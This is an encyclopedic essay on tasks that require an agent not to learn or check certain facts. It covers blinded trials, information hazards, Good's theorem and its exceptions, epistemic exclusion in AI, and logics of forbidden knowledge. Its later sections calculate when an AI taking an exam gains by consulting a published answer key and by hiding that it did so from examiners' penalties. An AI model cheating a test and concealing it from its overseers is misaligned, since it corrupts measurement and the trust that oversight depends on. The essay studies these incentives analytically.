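# Tasks that require an agent to avoid acquiring or checking certain knowledge

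## What it means for a task to require ignorance

Some tasks go wrong if the agent doing them, whether a person, an institution or a computer program, learns certain things along the way or checks them by certain means. The excluded matter is the fact, question or subject that the agent must avoid while working. Such arrangements are common and mostly uncontroversial. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's survey of how true information can do harm, lists jury impartiality, the anonymity of voters and reviewers, suspense in films and the measurement of the placebo effect among the accepted exceptions to a general presumption in favour of knowledge.

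In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment and which get the comparison. An outcome assessor later examines each patient and records the result, such as whether a leg ulcer has healed. If the trial is blinded, the assessor must do this without knowing which treatment each patient had, so the organisers withhold that information. Blinding, in general, means withholding information from a judge so that it cannot influence the judgement.

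A lawyer opens a confidential letter from the opposing lawyer to the opposing client, which a clerk sent her by mistake. She is not supposed to know its contents. She did nothing to obtain them, but professional rules limit what she may do next.

An AI system takes an exam whose questions and answers are published on the web. The system has a search tool, but the examiners want to find out whether it can work out the answers itself. The knowledge this task excludes is the published answer key.

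### Four things a rule may forbid

Acquiring knowledge means coming to know something by any route, such as being told, looking, inferring or checking. A rule that blocks one route can leave the others open, so it helps to distinguish them.

An agent has little control over what other people tell it, so a rule against being told must bind those people. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent therapy trials. Patients in such trials often cannot avoid knowing which treatment they received. Of the 44 trials with blinded assessors, 27 described how they kept the assessors blind. The most common measures, used in 16 trials, were directed at patients. Many teams asked patients not to mention their treatment and repeated the request at each assessment. Other teams put clinicians and assessors at separate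 sites, and one had assessors leave team meetings before anyone discussed treatment.

Looking is something the agent does, such as opening the patient's file, reading the letter to the end, or searching for the answer key. The organisers can forbid it or lock the file, and a good lock makes a rule against looking mostly unnecessary.

A person can infer information without having access to it. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, distinguishes two safeguards that are easy to confuse. Concealing the allocation list keeps the person who enrols patients from seeing the coming assignments, and randomising the sequence keeps that person from working them out from earlier ones. If a trial alternates two treatments, concealing the list doesn't help, because anyone who knows what the last patient got knows what the next one will get. Assessors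 can likewise infer the treatment when a patient describes her week in terms that she could only have picked up in therapy. Nobody can decide not to draw an obvious conclusion, so the practical remedy is usually to remove the evidence. One trial in O'Keeffe's review assigned a separate researcher to handle the only measure that would have revealed the treatment.

Checking, or verification, means gathering more evidence on whether something already suspected or claimed is true. An assessor who is fairly sure that a patient had the new therapy might ask, to be certain. A rule against checking requires her to leave the suspicion unsettled, which is different from never having looked. A check is permissible if it settles what the task needs without revealing excluded information or using access that the agent was not given, as when the lawyer reads the address line to find out whether the letter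 was meant for her.

It can be hard to check whether someone has remained ignorant. In some trials, researchers ask assessors, after they have collected the data, to guess which treatment each patient had, on the theory that blind assessors should do no better than chance. O'Keeffe calls the practice controversial. An assessor who has watched a patient recover will tend to guess the new treatment, and if that treatment works, she will often be right even though nobody told her which treatment the patient had.

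The three tasks forbid different combinations of these routes. The assessor should not learn the allocation by any of the four. The lawyer may infer as much as she likes about her opponent's position from court filings and conduct in negotiations, since that is part of her job. In the exam, the examiners want the system to reach the answers in the key by inference, so they restrict only how it gets them.

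### Duties that begin once someone knows

A duty not to acquire or check something differs from a duty not to disclose it and from a duty not to use it. A doctor who knows a patient's diagnosis must not tell the patient's employer, and a company director who knows about a coming takeover must not trade on it. Both acquired their knowledge properly, and their duties make sense only because they have it. A duty not to disclose often accompanies a duty not to acquire. In a blinded trial, somebody has to hold the allocation list and keep it from the assessor, who must not learn what it contains.

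One reason the organisers don't simply give the assessor the list and tell her to ignore it is that knowing what it says could affect her judgement without her intending it. Bostrom cites an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who had seen a larger number gave larger estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. A second reason is that an outsider can seldom tell whether someone has used what she knows. And according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique reliably corrects for this kind of bias once it has entered a trial.

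### Grounds for requiring ignorance

Biased judgement, which applies in the assessor's case, is one of at least six reasons a task can require ignorance. Another is that knowledge can invalidate a test. An exam score stops measuring ability if the candidate has already seen the answers. A subtler version of this problem occurs in statistics. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If they check the data repeatedly as it comes in, ready to stop at the first significant result, each check adds another opportunity for a false positive. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* puts the false-positive rate after five such interim checks at closer to 19% than to 5%. Trials do need interim checks, for instance to stop early when a treatment is clearly working. The usual solution is to have an independent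 committee check the data and to set a stricter threshold beforehand. One trial quoted in the guideline used thresholds of 0.1% at each of two interim analyses and 4.9% at the end, which kept the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Other reasons for requiring ignorance concern the person the knowledge is about. Reading someone's private letters wrongs her even if the reader never tells anyone what is in them. Bostrom notes that people may treasure their privacy and find it infringed simply by what others know. The misdirected letter is partly such a case, because the opposing client still has a claim to confidentiality despite the clerk's mistake.

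Some knowledge is dangerous to hold. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by what is passed on. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The general idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard, because a capable developer can fill in the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility that was already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the concealed idea is valuable. Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so the fact that information is hazardous is not by itself a reason to suppress it. But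 it is a reason why someone whose task does not require the pathogen's sequence should not have it.

Knowing something can also expose a person to pressure. When Stalin's wife Nadezhda Alliluyeva died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the official cause was appendicitis, and people who knew otherwise were in grave danger. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in a trial that was allegedly about something else. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. Blackmail involves a related but milder hazard, which he calls a commitment hazard, because a blackmailer can't pressure a target who doesn't know that he has compromising information about her.

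Finally, some knowledge can be acquired only through a harmful process. For example, researchers could discover some medical facts only by injuring the people they studied. The objection in such cases is to the process, and there may be nothing wrong with knowing the fact.

The ground for requiring ignorance determines which ways of learning a fact a rule must forbid. If knowing the allocation would bias an assessor, a rule that only forbids opening the file is too weak, because she would be biased however she found out. If the concern is that an experiment would cause harm, the rule can forbid the experiment and still allow any harmless way of learning the same fact. None of the six grounds excuses wilful ignorance, in which a person avoids knowledge she has a duty to have, usually to escape blame.

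### How much knowing spoils a judgement

The best-measured claim is that knowledge biases judgement. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) obtained usable data from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Within each trial, the treatment was the same and the patients were nearly all the same, so the main difference was what the assessors knew. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones would have mixed the effect of blinding with other differences between trials. The match was still imperfect, because every trial had some other difference that might have played a part, such as a delay between the two assessments or the use of nurses for one and physicians for the other. The results did not clearly depend on these differences.

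The measure takes a little explaining. An odds ratio here is the odds of failure (an unhealed wound, for example) among treated patients divided by the odds of failure in the comparison group. Below 1, it favours the treatment. For each trial the team then calculated

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

A value below 1 means that unblinded assessors rated the treatment as more effective than blinded assessors did. The pooled value was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which the team describes as an average exaggeration of 36%. For example, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, unblinded assessors would on average find about 0.51.

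Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, but the reduction was larger among treated patients (35%) than among comparison patients (18%), and that gap inflated the effect. In the 12 trials with the relevant data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Across all the trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the inflation. In one trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. Someone reading the unblinded assessors' records would have had little chance of spotting the bias, which is a further argument for withholding the allocation rather than trusting the assessor to disregard it.

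Hróbjartsson and colleagues caution that most of the outcomes required considerable personal judgement, and that none was as objective as death from any cause. They advise against using the average of 0.64 as a correction factor because results in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Some assessors were probably neutral and others hopeful, so the bias among the hopeful ones must be larger than the average.

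Later reviews give stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that made the comparison within trials. They obtained 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), an exaggeration of about 14%, and rated the evidence as moderate certainty. Comparisons between trials are less consistent. In the same review, twelve such studies gave 0.82, but the only one that adjusted for other features of the trials found no exaggeration (1.04, with very low certainty). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also reports a negligible effect, 1.01, from four studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes.

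These null results are weak evidence against the within-trial findings. Knowing the allocation can hardly change whether an assessor records a death, and pooling deaths with judgements about healing would dilute any bias in those judgements. It seems safe to say that knowing the allocation biases subjective assessments towards the new treatment on average. It is less certain whether the typical bias is nearer 14% or 36%.

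### The question in AI alignment

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, the subject first appeared as a proposed limit on what an AI models. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, used the term for a hypothetical restriction under which an AI would not model, and ideally would not want to model, some part of reality. He wrote the entry for the wiki Arbital, whose page *Task-directed AGI* lists epistemic exclusion among the topics relevant to building an AI that carries out orders of limited scope. Yudkowsky noted then that nobody had investigated how to make such a restriction last. How to specify one is still an open question, and *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the position stated in its title.

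## Why a goal-directed agent wants to look

An agent with a goal usually does better if it knows more before it acts, so a task that requires ignorance usually puts it at a disadvantage. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate how large the disadvantage is. Its central result here is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent. Ramsey had already proved in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note he left unpublished when he died in 1930, that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes another forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers neglected.

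### The theorem and its proof

Utility is a number measuring how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. An ideal Bayesian agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. When it learns something, it conditionalises, which means that its new probability for each possibility is its old probability for that possibility given what it learned.

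Suppose that such an agent can either choose now or make a free observation and then choose. The theorem compares the two plans. In the form that *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives it, with the notation spelled out, it is

average over results i of [the highest expected utility of any act, given i] ≥ the highest expected utility of any act now

The proof takes four steps.

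1. Call the act that the agent would choose without looking *a*.
2. Looking doesn't take *a* away. Whatever the result, the agent then picks the act that is best given that result, and this act is at least as good, given that result, as *a*.
3. Average over all the results, weighting each by its probability. The agent's later choices have an average value at least as high as the average value of *a*.
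4. The average value of *a* after looking is simply its expected utility before looking. So looking first is at least as good as choosing now, and it is strictly better if some possible result would make the agent prefer a different act.

Step 4 relies on the fact that an agent's present probabilities are the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, gives an example with a weather forecast. Someone thinks there is a 65% chance that the forecaster will predict rain, which would raise her probability of rain to 0.9, and a 35% chance of a dry forecast, which would lower it to 0.05. The average is about 0.6, so that must be her probability of rain now. She can expect the forecast to make her better informed, but she can't expect it, on average, to raise or lower her probability.

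### What a look is worth

Suppose a closed box holds either a red card or a blue card, and the agent gives red a probability of 0.6. It names a colour and receives 10 if the colour matches the card and nothing otherwise. Without looking, it does best by naming red, for an expected result of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it can look first, it will always name the right colour and receive 10. Looking therefore improves its expected result by 4. The improvement in expected result from learning something before choosing is called the value of information.

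Less reliable information about the card is worth less. If an informant names the right colour 80% of the time, the agent should follow his tip, which raises its expected winnings from 6 to 8. If he is right only 55% of the time, the agent should name red whatever he says, because it expects 6 by ignoring him and only 5.5 by following him. His tip is then worth nothing, though it does no harm if the agent uses it properly, and this is the case of equality in the theorem.

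Now suppose the box is an exam question with two possible answers, worth 10 marks. A candidate that is 60% sure of the right answer from its own reasoning expects 6 marks. If it reads the answer key, it gets 10, so looking still gains it 4 marks. But a candidate that is 95% sure would also get 10 after reading the key, so the score no longer measures ability. The candidate's calculation leaves out this loss because its utility is the score.

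The theorem would not apply to a candidate who cared about the exam being an accurate measurement, because looking would spoil the exam and so lower the candidate's utility. It is sensible to want candidates to care about this, but most exams, and most ways of training an AI system, reward the score.

The incentive to look also continues after the first look. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* deals with markets in which a buyer can inspect information before paying for it. If inspection is free, the buyer will want to inspect more and more at each step, because they can always decline to buy afterwards.

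### When others react to what the agent knows

The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian "lore" according to which apparent exceptions to Good's theorem are really cases where learning has a hidden cost. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, instead calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as it is usually stated. The disagreement is partly about what to call a cost. For a task that requires ignorance, it matters when an agent would choose, for its own reasons, not to look, and that depends on which of the proof's assumptions fails.

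The proof assumes that looking does not change what the agent looks at. This is true of a card's colour, but other people may act differently if they know what an agent knows. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that nobody can deter an adversary with a threat the adversary cannot understand. He also imagines two people bargaining by letter, where each can sign a binding final offer. If one of them cannot receive letters, and the other knows it, the one who cannot be reached has the advantage, because no offer from the other can deter him from committing himself first.

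Leaving letters unopened protects a blackmail victim only if the blackmailer knows she does it. Suppose he can demand 5 from her by letter and bind himself to do 8 worth of damage if she refuses. If she reads her mail, she pays and loses 5. If she never opens letters and he knows that, he has no reason to send one, and she loses nothing. If she never opens letters but he doesn't know that, he sends the demand, gets no reply and does the damage, so she loses 8.

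The example violates act-state independence, the assumption that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the relevant states, because being open to letters raises the probability of a demand from zero to one. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this assumption among the theorem's requirements and notes that additional information can lower expected utility without it.

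Strategic ignorance of this kind gives the victim a reason to *seem* ignorant. If she could read her post while the blackmailer still believed that she didn't, she would lose nothing. Real ignorance is better only because, as Schelling says of bargaining claims in general, a true claim is easier to prove than a false one.

### When the agent's probabilities are imprecise

The theorem also assumes that the agent has one definite probability for everything. Many philosophers think that a rational agent with little evidence may have only a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.7. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine the conflict between this view and the equally attractive view that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.

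To see where the conflict comes from, suppose a referee has tossed a fair coin out of sight and drawn a ball from an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. The agent can take a sure 4 or a bet that pays 10 if the coin landed heads. The bet is worth 5, so the agent prefers it. The referee then offers to say whether the coin and the ball "match", where heads matches black and tails matches white. If they match, the probability of heads becomes the proportion of black balls, and if they don't, it becomes the proportion of white balls. Either proportion could be anything from 0 to 1, so either answer replaces a precise probability of 0.5 with an unknown one.

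An agent that judges a bet by its lowest possible expected value now values this one at 0 and takes the sure 4. Before the referee speaks, the agent can foresee this and still values the bet at 5, so it would pay up to 1 for the referee to keep quiet. The result depends on this cautious rule as well as on the agent's imprecise beliefs. An agent that settled on a single probability within the range after hearing the answer might well keep the bet.

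*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) studies such cases and a more technical exception. Some theories of probability allow an agent to spread its belief evenly over infinitely many possibilities. Averaging can then fail, so that every possible observation would make an act look worse than it does now, and step 4 of the proof no longer holds. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* rules this out by requiring "countably additive proper priors".

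### When the agent would rather commit itself

Buchak argues that having faith in a claim means taking an action that risks the claim being false, and preferring to commit to that action before seeing more evidence rather than wait for the evidence and then decide. In her example, a man finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence about whether his wife is cheating on him. If he opens it to decide how to treat her, Buchak argues, he lacks faith in her, however confident he was beforehand.

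Whether this can be rational depends first on what the agent loses by looking. In her standard example, an act yields 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a safe alternative yields 1 either way. Suppose the act is telling a friend a secret, and the agent is 90% sure that the friend will keep it. Telling is then worth 9. The agent would change its mind only if its confidence fell below 10%, which would take evidence more than 81 times as likely if the friend is a gossip as if the friend is trustworthy. A third party's opinion is seldom that strong, so asking for one is usually worth nothing. Even conclusive evidence would raise the expected value only from 9 to 9.1. If we drop just the assumption that the agent loses nothing by looking, and say that the delay takes 0.2 off the value of telling a trustworthy friend, then looking loses 0.18 on average and the agent should commit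 itself at once.

Buchak's more controversial claim is that an agent can rationally refuse evidence that takes no money or effort to get. The claim rests on her alternative to expected utility theory, which lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less and the worst outcome counts for more.

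Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, work with r(x) = x² and a lottery of 100 tickets. An agent who holds one ticket, and for whom a dollar is a unit of utility, can choose between two prizes. The safe prize is $1,000 whatever the ticket. The risky prize is nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. She values the risky prize at

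0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.10

and so she takes the safe one. Suppose that someone now offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky prize gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000, which she values at about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both prizes pay $1,000 and the choice makes no difference. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the risky prize, which she values at less than the safe one, and she would rather not be told. An agent who maximised expected utility would have valued the risky prize at 1,090 and chosen it from the start, so the information could not have hurt her.

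According to Buchak, the cautious agent fears misleading evidence, which makes it rational to switch to an act that in fact turns out worse. Relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of this. The chance of useful guidance always outweighs that risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but it may not for an agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The danger is greatest when the agent is already confident and the possible counterevidence would be inconclusive.

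This exception holds only if, as Campbell-Moore and Salow assume, the agent cannot trust herself to stick to a plan. If she could commit to taking the safe prize whatever she heard, hearing it would do no harm, and a version of Good's result would hold again. The theory itself is also disputed. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only agents who maximise expected utility are rational, which Buchak denies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Philosophers are still developing her approach, most recently Easwaran (2026) in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

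Even if Buchak is right, faith in her sense does not stop an agent from looking at evidence. On her account, a believer who searches historical evidence to persuade others still has faith, as long as his own conduct does not depend on what he finds. Someone who assesses patients in a clinical trial could likewise commit to a procedure and still read the allocation list out of curiosity, because her commitment would govern her actions, not what she knows.

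### When the agent doubts its own judgement

Good assumed that the agent is certain to update correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that if an agent is unsure whether it will conditionalise, rationality can require it to reject free and relevant information. In the card example, the poor informant's tip is right 55% of the time and harmless to an agent that ignores it. But an agent that knows it won't be able to resist following the tip expects 5.5 if it hears the tip and 6 if it doesn't, so it should avoid hearing it.

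This exception is the closest to ordinary professional practice. An outcome assessor who wants accurate ratings, and who knows how strongly treatment labels sway assessors, has her own reason to avoid learning the allocation and may welcome blinding. The exam candidate has no such reason, because it can use an answer key to score higher.

### Imposing the limit from outside

If none of these exceptions applies and the benefits of looking outweigh the drawbacks, an agent that maximises expected utility will look if it can. Whoever sets the task can prevent or discourage this by removing access, imposing a hard constraint or attaching a penalty.

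Removing access does not change the agent's incentive to look. The candidate with 4 marks to gain would still give up anything less than that to get round the lock. A hard constraint removes looking from the options the agent will consider, however many marks it would gain. But any route to the answer that the constraint does not cover is still worth 4 marks, and so is removing the constraint, if the agent can do so.

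A penalty works by changing the payoffs. Schelling describes a man who wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Since he could gain at most $4,000 by going above $16,000, the forfeit would leave him worse off. The bet works because the price he pays is easy to observe. It also depends on the third party's willingness to enforce it, and Schelling points out that the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer.

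Looking at an answer key is much harder to see than the price of a house. Suppose that the examiners detect one look in ten and that a candidate keeps its marks when they catch it. With a penalty F, looking is worth 10 − 0.1F on average, and not looking is worth 6. To make looking the worse choice, F must be more than 40, ten times the gain. In general,

penalty > gain from looking ÷ probability of detection

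If the detection rate were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 400. Cancelling a caught candidate's marks accounts for 10 of the 40, so the rest must come from a further penalty.

The required penalty also depends on how much the candidate already knows. One that is 95% sure of its answer gains only 0.5 by looking, so a penalty above 5 will deter it. One that can only guess gains 5, so the penalty must exceed 50. A penalty of 45 would therefore deter the able candidates but not the one that is guessing, whose score would be most distorted by looking. If one look reveals the answers to twenty questions that the candidate would otherwise have to guess, the gain is 100 and the threshold rises to 1,000.

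Penalising looks also gives the candidate a reason to hide what it would otherwise have done openly, and a larger penalty does not remove this problem. The examiners can penalise only the looks they detect, so a candidate can reduce its expected penalty either by not looking or by hiding the look better. Suppose the penalty is 50 and the examiners detect one look in ten. The expected penalty is then 5, so a candidate that is 60% sure of its answer, and would gain 4 by looking, will not look at the key. But if it can halve the chance of detection by giving up 0.5 to hide the look, its expected penalty falls to 2.5. Its total expected loss from looking is then 3, which is less than the gain of 4, so it will look and hide that it did.

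Raising the penalty to 200 would deter this candidate again, since a 5% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 10. It would also make concealment more valuable, because each percentage point off the chance of detection would now cut the expected loss by 2 instead of 0.5. A candidate that could bring the chance of detection below 2% would still look. The same arithmetic applies when developers train an AI system by penalising the looks they catch. If the system looks without being caught, it escapes the penalty just as it would by not looking, and it may earn a higher score.

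A smaller penalty for candidates that admit looking can remove part of this incentive. With the original figures, a candidate that has looked and stays silent faces an expected penalty of 5. If the examiners set the penalty for an admitted look at 4.5, it still exceeds the gain of 4 from looking, and a candidate that has looked anyway does better to admit it. But a candidate that can halve its chance of detection by giving up 0.5 expects to lose only 3 by hiding the look, so it will stay silent.

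## Stating what must not be known

Anyone who blocks, forbids or penalises a way of finding something out has to specify what the agent must not learn. This is difficult because an agent that knows enough related facts can often infer the excluded one. Yudkowsky's entry on epistemic exclusion centres on this difficulty and illustrates it with an example involving a basement and a number.

### The basement and the number 333

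Under his definition, the AI either has no model of the excluded part of reality or has one from a restricted class that excludes the most accurate models. His example of the second, looser case is an AI that models human minds only in a tightly restricted way, partly so that it will not manipulate its programmers.

Suppose a householder wants an AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in her basement. Its designers delete all records of the basement and forbid the system to represent it. Yudkowsky expects many naive solutions like this to fail, because the AI would build something that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role. This would make its other predictions more accurate.

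The AI still has to predict the householder's electricity bill, her shopping and the noises her neighbours hear through the wall. A freezer in her basement would affect all three, so the AI would predict them better if it tracked some quantity that rises when she buys meat in bulk and adds a steady amount to the bill. Even if nothing in the system were labelled "freezer", anyone who understood that quantity could tell that she had one.

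In the second example, Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be an excellent mathematician without ever finding out, or wanting to find out, whether 333 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). A competent mathematician has many ways of noticing that 333 isn't prime.

One is an old procedure called casting out nines, which uses the fact that 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1:

333 = 3 × (99 + 1) + 3 × (9 + 1) + 3 = (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3)

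333 = (3 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3). The first bracket is a multiple of 9, so 9 divides 333 if it divides the sum of the digits. That sum is 9, so 333 is not prime (it is 9 × 37). The same procedure works for every whole number, and a good mathematician needs it for numbers other than 333. Yudkowsky wonders whether the AI would have to ignore the procedure whenever it saw 333 written in decimal.

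He also asks what would happen if somebody told the AI to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The answer is 300 + 30 + 3 = 333, and the question already includes the factor 3. If the AI answers correctly, it has everything it needs to see that 333 is not prime. Otherwise it must give a wrong answer or refuse, and a refusal can itself be a clue.

Other parts of arithmetic also reveal whether 333 is prime. There are 67 primes up to 332 and still 67 up to 334, so a table of these totals shows that 333 is not prime, even with the entry for 333 deleted. Whenever the designers block one of these routes, the mathematician loses some ordinary arithmetic.

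### An exclusion that is good enough

Yudkowsky does not conclude that exclusion is hopeless. He points out that anyone who wants to exclude knowledge will have a practical reason, and some level of exclusion will be good enough for that purpose. That might not require a system to be as accurate as possible about everything else while having no accuracy about the excluded part. His examples are AI systems that should not model humans in too much detail, or should not model distant alien civilisations and superintelligences.

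The householder may only want to keep her papers private. The AI can then know that she has a freezer, and she may accept a less accurate forecast of her electricity bill if the AI never looks into what else is in the basement. But as long as its designers reward it for accurate forecasts, it still gains by building a substitute model. The designers have to deliberately give up some accuracy, and they need a way to measure how much the AI can still tell about the basement.

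The concession helps less with 333. A person can have a vague idea of what is in a basement, but one line of arithmetic settles whether 333 is prime, so a competent mathematician can hardly have only a vague idea of the answer.

### A logic of permitted and forbidden knowledge

Writing a rule in symbols can reveal problems that ordinary language conceals. The relevant branches of logic are epistemic logic, which deals with knowledge, and deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) notes that, with a few exceptions, logicians have done little to combine them systematically, although many problems about obligation depend on what people know.

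Let *Kp* mean that the agent knows that p, and *Op* that p ought to be true. Logicians usually explain both in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. *Kp* is true if p is true in every world that the agent cannot rule out. *Op* is true if p is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. Something is permitted if it is true in at least one ideal world. A ban on knowing p is then written *O(not Kp)*, which means that the agent does not know p in any ideal world.

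Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) used these ideas to write privacy rules in *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*. In their setting, a Sender, such as a web server, holds a database and passes information to a Recipient. The policy lists what the Recipient may and may not know, and the Sender, acting as a security monitor, works out which messages it may send.

The more common approach is to list the forbidden messages. This is easy to enforce with a filter, but the list is hard to complete. For example, a ban on naming people does not stop someone from asking about everybody who was born in Amsterdam on a certain day, drives a blue Mercedes and is married to a person from Paris. A policy about knowledge covers that question without mentioning it, as well as ways of getting the information that nobody has thought of yet, but enforcing it requires the monitor to reason about what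 the Recipient could infer.

Aucher and colleagues started from a logic that Frédéric Cuppens introduced in 1993 and later developed with Robert Demolombe. That logic could express what a user was permitted to know but could not derive which messages were permitted. Aucher and colleagues' logic adds two operations. The Sender can send a true message, which leads the Recipient to rule out the worlds in which it is false, or promulgate a norm, after which some worlds no longer count as ideal.

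Adopting a norm does not change what the Recipient knows. If the Sender discloses an address and then adopts a ban on knowing it, the ban is already broken, and further messages can't repair this because they only add to his knowledge. Many policy languages treat norms as constraints that nobody can violate, so they can't describe this situation. Aucher and colleagues can describe it and attach further duties to it, such as a duty to tell the Recipient that what he has learned is classified. The lawyer who has read a misdirected letter has similar duties.

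### An order that gives the fact away

Suppose that someone orders an agent not to learn that p. The agent can reason as follows.

1. Knowledge implies truth, so nobody can know p unless p is true.
2. If p were false, I could not break this order whatever I did.
3. People do not usually bother to forbid the impossible.
4. Somebody has given me this order, so p is probably true.

The mathematician who is ordered not to learn that 333 has a factor other than 1 and itself can therefore infer that it has one. In Aucher and colleagues' example, someone asks whether a person is a secret agent and is told "I cannot tell this to you". The asker infers that the person is an agent, because otherwise the answer would have been no.

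An appendix to the 2011 article extends the logic and turns this inference into the theorem that p is true whenever the Recipient must not know p. This can't be a law of logic. The extension requires ideal worlds to share the plain facts of the actual one, so if p is false, it is false in every ideal world, and the Recipient doesn't know it in any of them. In this logic, that is enough to make it true that the Recipient must not know p. The theorem then implies that p is true, which is a contradiction. The inference needs step 3, an assumption about why people give orders, and it fails if people sometimes forbid the impossible, for instance to mislead.

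One remedy is to keep the order secret by adding a second ban, on letting the Recipient know that he must not know p. This works in a database, where the Sender enforces the rule and the Recipient never has to see it, though the Sender still needs some reply when the Recipient asks. Some earlier systems give false answers to protect a secret, but Aucher and colleagues assume that the Sender never lies. Keeping the order secret doesn't work for an agent that has to follow the rule itself, since the agent must know the rule.

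A better remedy is to forbid the agent to learn *whether* p:

O(not Kp and not K(not p))

The agent could break this order whether p is true or false, so the wording favours neither. Blinded trials already use a rule of this form, which forbids an assessor to find out which treatment a patient had.

Careful wording cannot keep the answer hidden if whether the order is given depends on that answer. A press officer who says "no" when asked about ordinary people, but "I can't discuss whether anyone is a secret agent" when asked about secret agents, still gives the agents away, so she has to refuse in every case. Even an order given regardless of the answer identifies the question. An employee told not to find out whether his firm is planning a merger learns that somebody thinks the question is worth protecting.

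A policy can avoid naming the question by listing only what the agent may know. Aucher and colleagues call a policy restrictive if it forbids everything it doesn't permit, and permissive if it permits everything it doesn't forbid. Under a restrictive policy, the employee's instructions need never mention a merger. But whoever writes the list must foresee everything the employee will need. The employee may also work out the merger if the list includes the legal department's hotel bookings and the other firm's address.

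### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose that an agent knows q and also knows that q implies p. Standard epistemic logic takes it as an axiom that knowledge carries over to consequences:

Kq and K(q → p) together give Kp

A ban on knowing p therefore requires the agent to lack knowledge of q, of the connection between q and p, or of both, but it doesn't determine which of these the agent must lack.

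In Aucher and colleagues' main example, a server keeps a log of the websites that each user visits. To protect the users, the operators replace names with numbers. One table, *c*, links users to numbers, and another, *e*, links numbers to websites. Anyone with both tables can work out the excluded fact *v*, which is who visited which site. The policy allows the Recipient to know *c* and allows him to know *e*, but forbids him to know *v*.

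*Privacy policies with modal logic* (Aucher, Boella and van der Torre, 2010) derives that the Sender may at first send either table, but not both at once. After it has sent *e*, it may no longer send *c*, and vice versa. Security specialists call this type of arrangement a Chinese wall, where a user may access either of two pieces of information but never both.

A list of forbidden messages could produce the same result with two rules, one for each order of sending. But suppose the operators computed the numbers from the names with a formula called a hash function. A Recipient who gets the function can rebuild *c*, so the function together with *e* also gives *v*. The two rules don't cover this case. In the logic, once the monitor is told that the function yields *c*, it will refuse to send the function after *e* without needing a new rule.

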